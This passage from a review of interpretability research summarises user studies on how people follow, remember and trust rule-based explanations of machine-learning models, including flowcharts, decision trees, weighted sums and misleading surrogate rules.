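Agreement rose significantly in all three experiments. Scores rose significantly in the first and third but not in the second (p = .14). Skirzyński and colleagues point out that the second version is the easiest, because most people look at the nearest rewards first anyway, which is the right thing to do in that version.

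People followed the rules less closely than one might expect from the rules' length. The rule for the second version is to reveal the three first steps and then stop, but only 37% of players with the flowchart reached agreement above 80%. This is partly due to how agreement is measured, since a player who reveals two of the three places and stops gets only 67%. For the most complicated rule, the share above 80% was 25%, and those players had practiced far more. The third experiment took 51 minutes on average, compared with about 10 for the others, and the researchers excluded the 30 people who needed four or more attempts at a quiz.

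A fourth experiment, with 440 players and all three versions of the game, compared the flowcharts with feedback. After their first move, players in the feedback group learned whether it lay on the best route, and had to wait if it did not. Median agreement was 49.8% with the flowcharts and 34.9% with feedback, and median scores were 20.10 and 14.25. In the version with the largest amounts at the beginning, neither difference was significant. The feedback was also a weak comparison because it concerned the move, which depends partly on luck, and did not cover which places to reveal.

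One limit of these experiments is that the players never saw a formula. Skirzyński and colleagues translated the predicates into questions by hand, turning "is previous observed max", for example, into "Was the previously observed value a 48?", and adjusted the wording after pilot tests. The experiments therefore show that people can use a carefully edited version of the rules. In their 2023 work on human strategies, Skirzyński and colleagues automated the translation, though someone still has to write the dictionary that gives an English phrase for each predicate. They report that the resulting descriptions were about as understandable as ones written by people.

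The other limitation is how the players were paid. Players with a flowchart were told to follow it and earned a bonus for agreeing with it, while the others earned a bonus for their score. Part of the difference in agreement may therefore reflect effort or obedience. However, the payment makes the difference in scores more convincing, because the players who were paid for their scores scored lower.

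### Reading rules and remembering them

In the third experiment, players saw the flowchart's questions one at a time, and in the others they saw the whole flowchart on the screen. They never had to remember the rules, so these experiments do not show whether anyone could have followed them from memory. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested this with 340 people and two small neural networks, one for classifying wines and one for mushrooms. Some participants saw a decision tree that approximated the network, others saw a weighted sum with a number for how much each of the six attributes counts, and a third group saw a mixture of the two. In 40 trials, participants predicted the network's answer, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes without. The tree and the weighted sum each matched the network in 90% of the cases shown, so someone who followed either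 one perfectly would have scored 90%, while guessing would have given 50%.

| | Tree in view | Tree hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

Hiding the weighted sum made no significant difference. People may find it easier to remember that one attribute matters a lot than to remember a sequence of thresholds. The difficulty of remembering thresholds would not affect an auditor who can consult the rules, but it might affect an operator who has to react in seconds.

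Neither kind of explanation was better overall. For mushrooms, people predicted better with the tree in view than with the weights (78.7% against 65.6%). For wine, they did better with the weights when working from memory (72.3% against 63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues think the results differed partly because the mushroom network's behaviour is further from a weighted sum, and partly because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. The earlier comparisons of rules and weights that they review also had conflicting results.

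In another 40 trials, participants had to change one attribute so that the network's answer would change. For wine, only 26.8% of attempts succeeded with rules, compared with 43.6% with weights, even though a rule gives an exact threshold to cross. People who had seen the rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past the threshold, but the network's own boundary was often somewhere else. This problem comes from using the tree as a surrogate, since its thresholds would have been the right ones if the tree had been making the decisions.

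### Unordered rules and ordered lists

In the best-known comparison of rule formats, from 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec gave 47 students on a data mining course either an unordered rule set or an ordered rule list, both learned from the same medical records. The students described in words which patients the model would diagnose with a given disease. With the rule set, 81% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 17% for the list. The students also answered true-or-false questions about whether certain facts were enough for a diagnosis, and got 97% right with the rule set and 82% with the list.

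A common mistake with the list was forgetting that a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. Even careful readers can struggle with these hidden conditions, which the first section describes. Siala and colleagues note that finding a minimal reason for a decision list's output is NP-hard, and therefore beyond what people can generally do.

The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because the rule set and the list came from different learning methods and so differed in content, and because the students were used to logical conditions. Lawless and colleagues cite the 2016 study as evidence that unordered rules take less effort to understand, and it supports that claim. They also assume that fewer rules and fewer conditions make a rule set more interpretable, but the study did not vary the number of rules or test this assumption.

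### How size affects speed and errors

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the size and structure of rule sets. The rules were about aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A clinical version matched symptoms with types of medicine, and a recipe version matched situations with types of food. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or worked out whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact about the alien changed.

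The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time for a correct answer, averaged over the three tasks.

| Change to the rule set | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's recommendation | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Writing the concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

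Intermediate concepts had significant effects in both versions. According to the published numbers, extra rules and longer recommendations had significant effects only in the clinical version, though the paper's text refers to the recipe version. Repetition had no significant effect in either. Rule learners often penalize overlapping rules, which repeat conditions, but Lage and colleagues suggest that length and new concepts deserve more attention.

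None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study, also found slower answers with little change in errors. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer when a question was harder. Under time pressure, they might have made more mistakes instead.

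An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. Lage and colleagues either named the concept and defined it once, or wrote it out in full in every rule. In a technical report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), they had predicted that naming would save time. Readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer with named concepts, perhaps because they had to look up the definition and then return to the rule. The richer predicates from an earlier section could cause the same problem, because an unfamiliar name can add more time than it saves. The researchers did not test whether the delay disappears once readers know the concept well.

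Only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues similarly excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, nearly as many as they kept. The results therefore describe people who can already work with logical rules, and a large share of the public apparently can't after a short tutorial.

The experiments also provide little evidence about width. Lage and colleagues lengthened the recommendations instead of the conditions, because people could scan the conditions quickly for the relevant words. A reader can reject a rule with ten literals after finding one that is false, so a wide rule may take much longer to check when it fires than when it does not.

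### Where formula size and readers disagree

The number of rules and literals predicts some of the difficulty people have. Each extra rule took readers about a second longer, and players followed the most complicated flowchart least closely. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) introduces rules in which one condition can list several acceptable values, which makes the rule sets much smaller. In a usability study, people answered questions about these rules faster and more accurately than questions about competing rule-based models.

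Other experiments did not find that shorter rules were easier to use. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared trees with two levels of questions, which have up to four paths, and trees with three levels, which have up to eight. The difference had no significant effect on people's performance, though this may only mean that both trees were small enough to be easy. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, giving a concept a name shortened the rules but slowed readers down.

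Longer rules can also be more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which people saw pairs of rules and chose the more plausible one. They tended to prefer the longer rule on two of the four datasets and did not clearly prefer the shorter one on any. Extra conditions may make a rule look better supported. As an earlier section described, about a third of the literals in many learned trees are unnecessary. Trimming a rule to its prime implicant could therefore make it a more precise reason but less persuasive to readers.

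Readers also differ in which form they prefer. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four forms of the same financial models: an equation, a "directional" rule and two kinds of points-based score. With every form, participants correctly answered 92 to 100% of the questions about how a condition affects the prediction. They found the equation the hardest, but disagreed about which of the others they would use. People who worked in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and a points-based form in 29%. AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% of cases and a points-based form in 72%. A count of literals cannot reflect this difference, and neither could the comprehension questions, because almost everyone answered them correctly.

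### Measuring readability without people

Experiments with people are too slow and expensive to compare thousands of policies. Kohler and colleagues therefore used two substitute measures for the roughly 40,000 policies described in the first section. They rewrote each policy as a plain program, with every calculation written out in order, and measured how long the program took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. The time stands for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the size for the effort of reading the whole policy.

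The two can differ considerably. A decision tree may be very long but quick to use, because each decision follows only one path. For a rule set, the time needed would also depend on the answer. Someone checking the delivery robot's rules can stop at the first rule that fires, but must check all three before concluding that the robot will drive on.

The policies had to be rewritten because the software hid most of the calculations in their original form. As a result, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements however many parameters they had. Kohler and colleagues make a related objection to comparing the time it takes to verify a tree and a network, as Bastani and colleagues did for Pong. The two kinds of verification use very different software, so the times may reflect the tools more than the policies.

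They validated their measurements by showing that these lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, such as that trees are easier to understand than linear formulas. This is a sensible check, but the user studies conflict with each other. In the experiment with wine and mushrooms, trees were better than weighted sums for some tasks and worse for others.

Both measurements also ignore what the predicates mean, so replacing "person ahead" with "feature 6 above 0.4" would barely change either measurement. They don't show whether a reader could remember the rules, spot a mistake in them or recognize a situation the rules handle badly.

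Bin Rawshan and colleagues took a different approach and built a program that simulates the readers. It contains several ways of reasoning that they had observed in interviews, such as tracing a path through the tree or adding up rough values. For each trial, it chooses the strategy s with the highest value:

$$V(s) = U(s) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[T(s)]$$

Here U is the chance of a correct answer, T is the time the strategy takes, and γ is how much the reader cares about time. The program also simulates forgetting parts of the explanation, at a rate fitted to each person. The program's accuracy at predicting the network's answer correlated strongly with people's accuracy across twelve conditions (r = 0.91). For the task of changing an answer, the correlation was 0.72.

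A simulation like this can represent memory and impatience, which byte counts leave out. However, the researchers fitted it to the same participants whose results it then reproduced. A harder test would be to predict how new people handle a kind of rule set the simulation has never been fitted to. The simulation also covers only the tasks of predicting and changing an answer, so it could not show whether a reader would notice a fault.

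### Can a short formula give false confidence?

A person who fully understands a short formula may believe they also understand the system it describes. The clearest evidence of this danger is the bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, described in the first section, in which most of the law students who saw only the surrogate would have trusted a classifier that used race and gender.

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the surrogate to mislead. They changed an existing rule-finding method so that it could not use race or gender, and gave it a bonus for each feature that people expect in a bail decision, such as earlier failures to appear in court. They prove that this can work whenever the forbidden features can be reconstructed well enough from the permitted ones. The experiment shows that a company with something to hide could produce a reassuring and mostly accurate rule set, but not how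 often a method that wasn't designed to mislead would produce a misleading one, although correlated features make that possible too.

The same experiment also gives good evidence for readable rules. When the students saw the classifier's actual rules, about nine in ten would not have trusted it. They could see the fault because race and gender appeared in the conditions. Lage and colleagues describe a similar case from medicine, in which a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of complications from pneumonia. Asthma patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively, and researchers discovered the error by inspecting the model.

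Some faults in a model appear only in unusual cases, so people cannot see them by reading the rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied this in four experiments with 3,800 people, using models that predict apartment prices from a weighted sum of either two or eight features. All participants in an experiment saw the same predictions, and some also saw the weights. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they were no more inclined to follow them when doing so would have helped.

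The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights corrected these prices less than people who could not. Two of the later experiments point to information overload as the reason, rather than the weights making people trust the model too much. When a note on the screen drew attention to the unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People who could see the weights also corrected the errors better when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model.

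Understanding how a model worked did not make people notice when it was wrong. Asking them to judge the case first, or pointing out what was unusual about it, helped more than showing them the model's workings. These models were not rule sets, but the findings matter for anyone who shows rules to an operator.

Readers' sense of understanding is not a reliable safeguard either. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of changing values. Each graph had a highlighted region that was supposed to show which part the AI had used. This region overlapped with the part it actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

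People who rated their own understanding of the AI higher were reliably better at predicting its decisions only when the highlighting used to explain them was fully correct. Some participants predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so testing only their predictions would have suggested that they understood it.

The highlighting showed where to look but did not state a rule, so readers of a rule set might do better. But they can easily make a similar mistake. In a building where people are the only obstacles, a visitor who believed that the delivery robot stops for *anything* within 2 m would correctly predict every stop it makes for a person. The misunderstanding would show only if the robot met some other obstacle, such as a box in the corridor.

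None of these experiments tested whether readers notice that a rule set is missing a condition, such as the robot's speed. When the rules are a surrogate for another system, software could help by running both and marking each case in which they disagree, much as the note pointed out the unusual apartments. If the rules themselves made the decisions, there would be no disagreement to mark, so the safety officer would still have to think of speed without that help.
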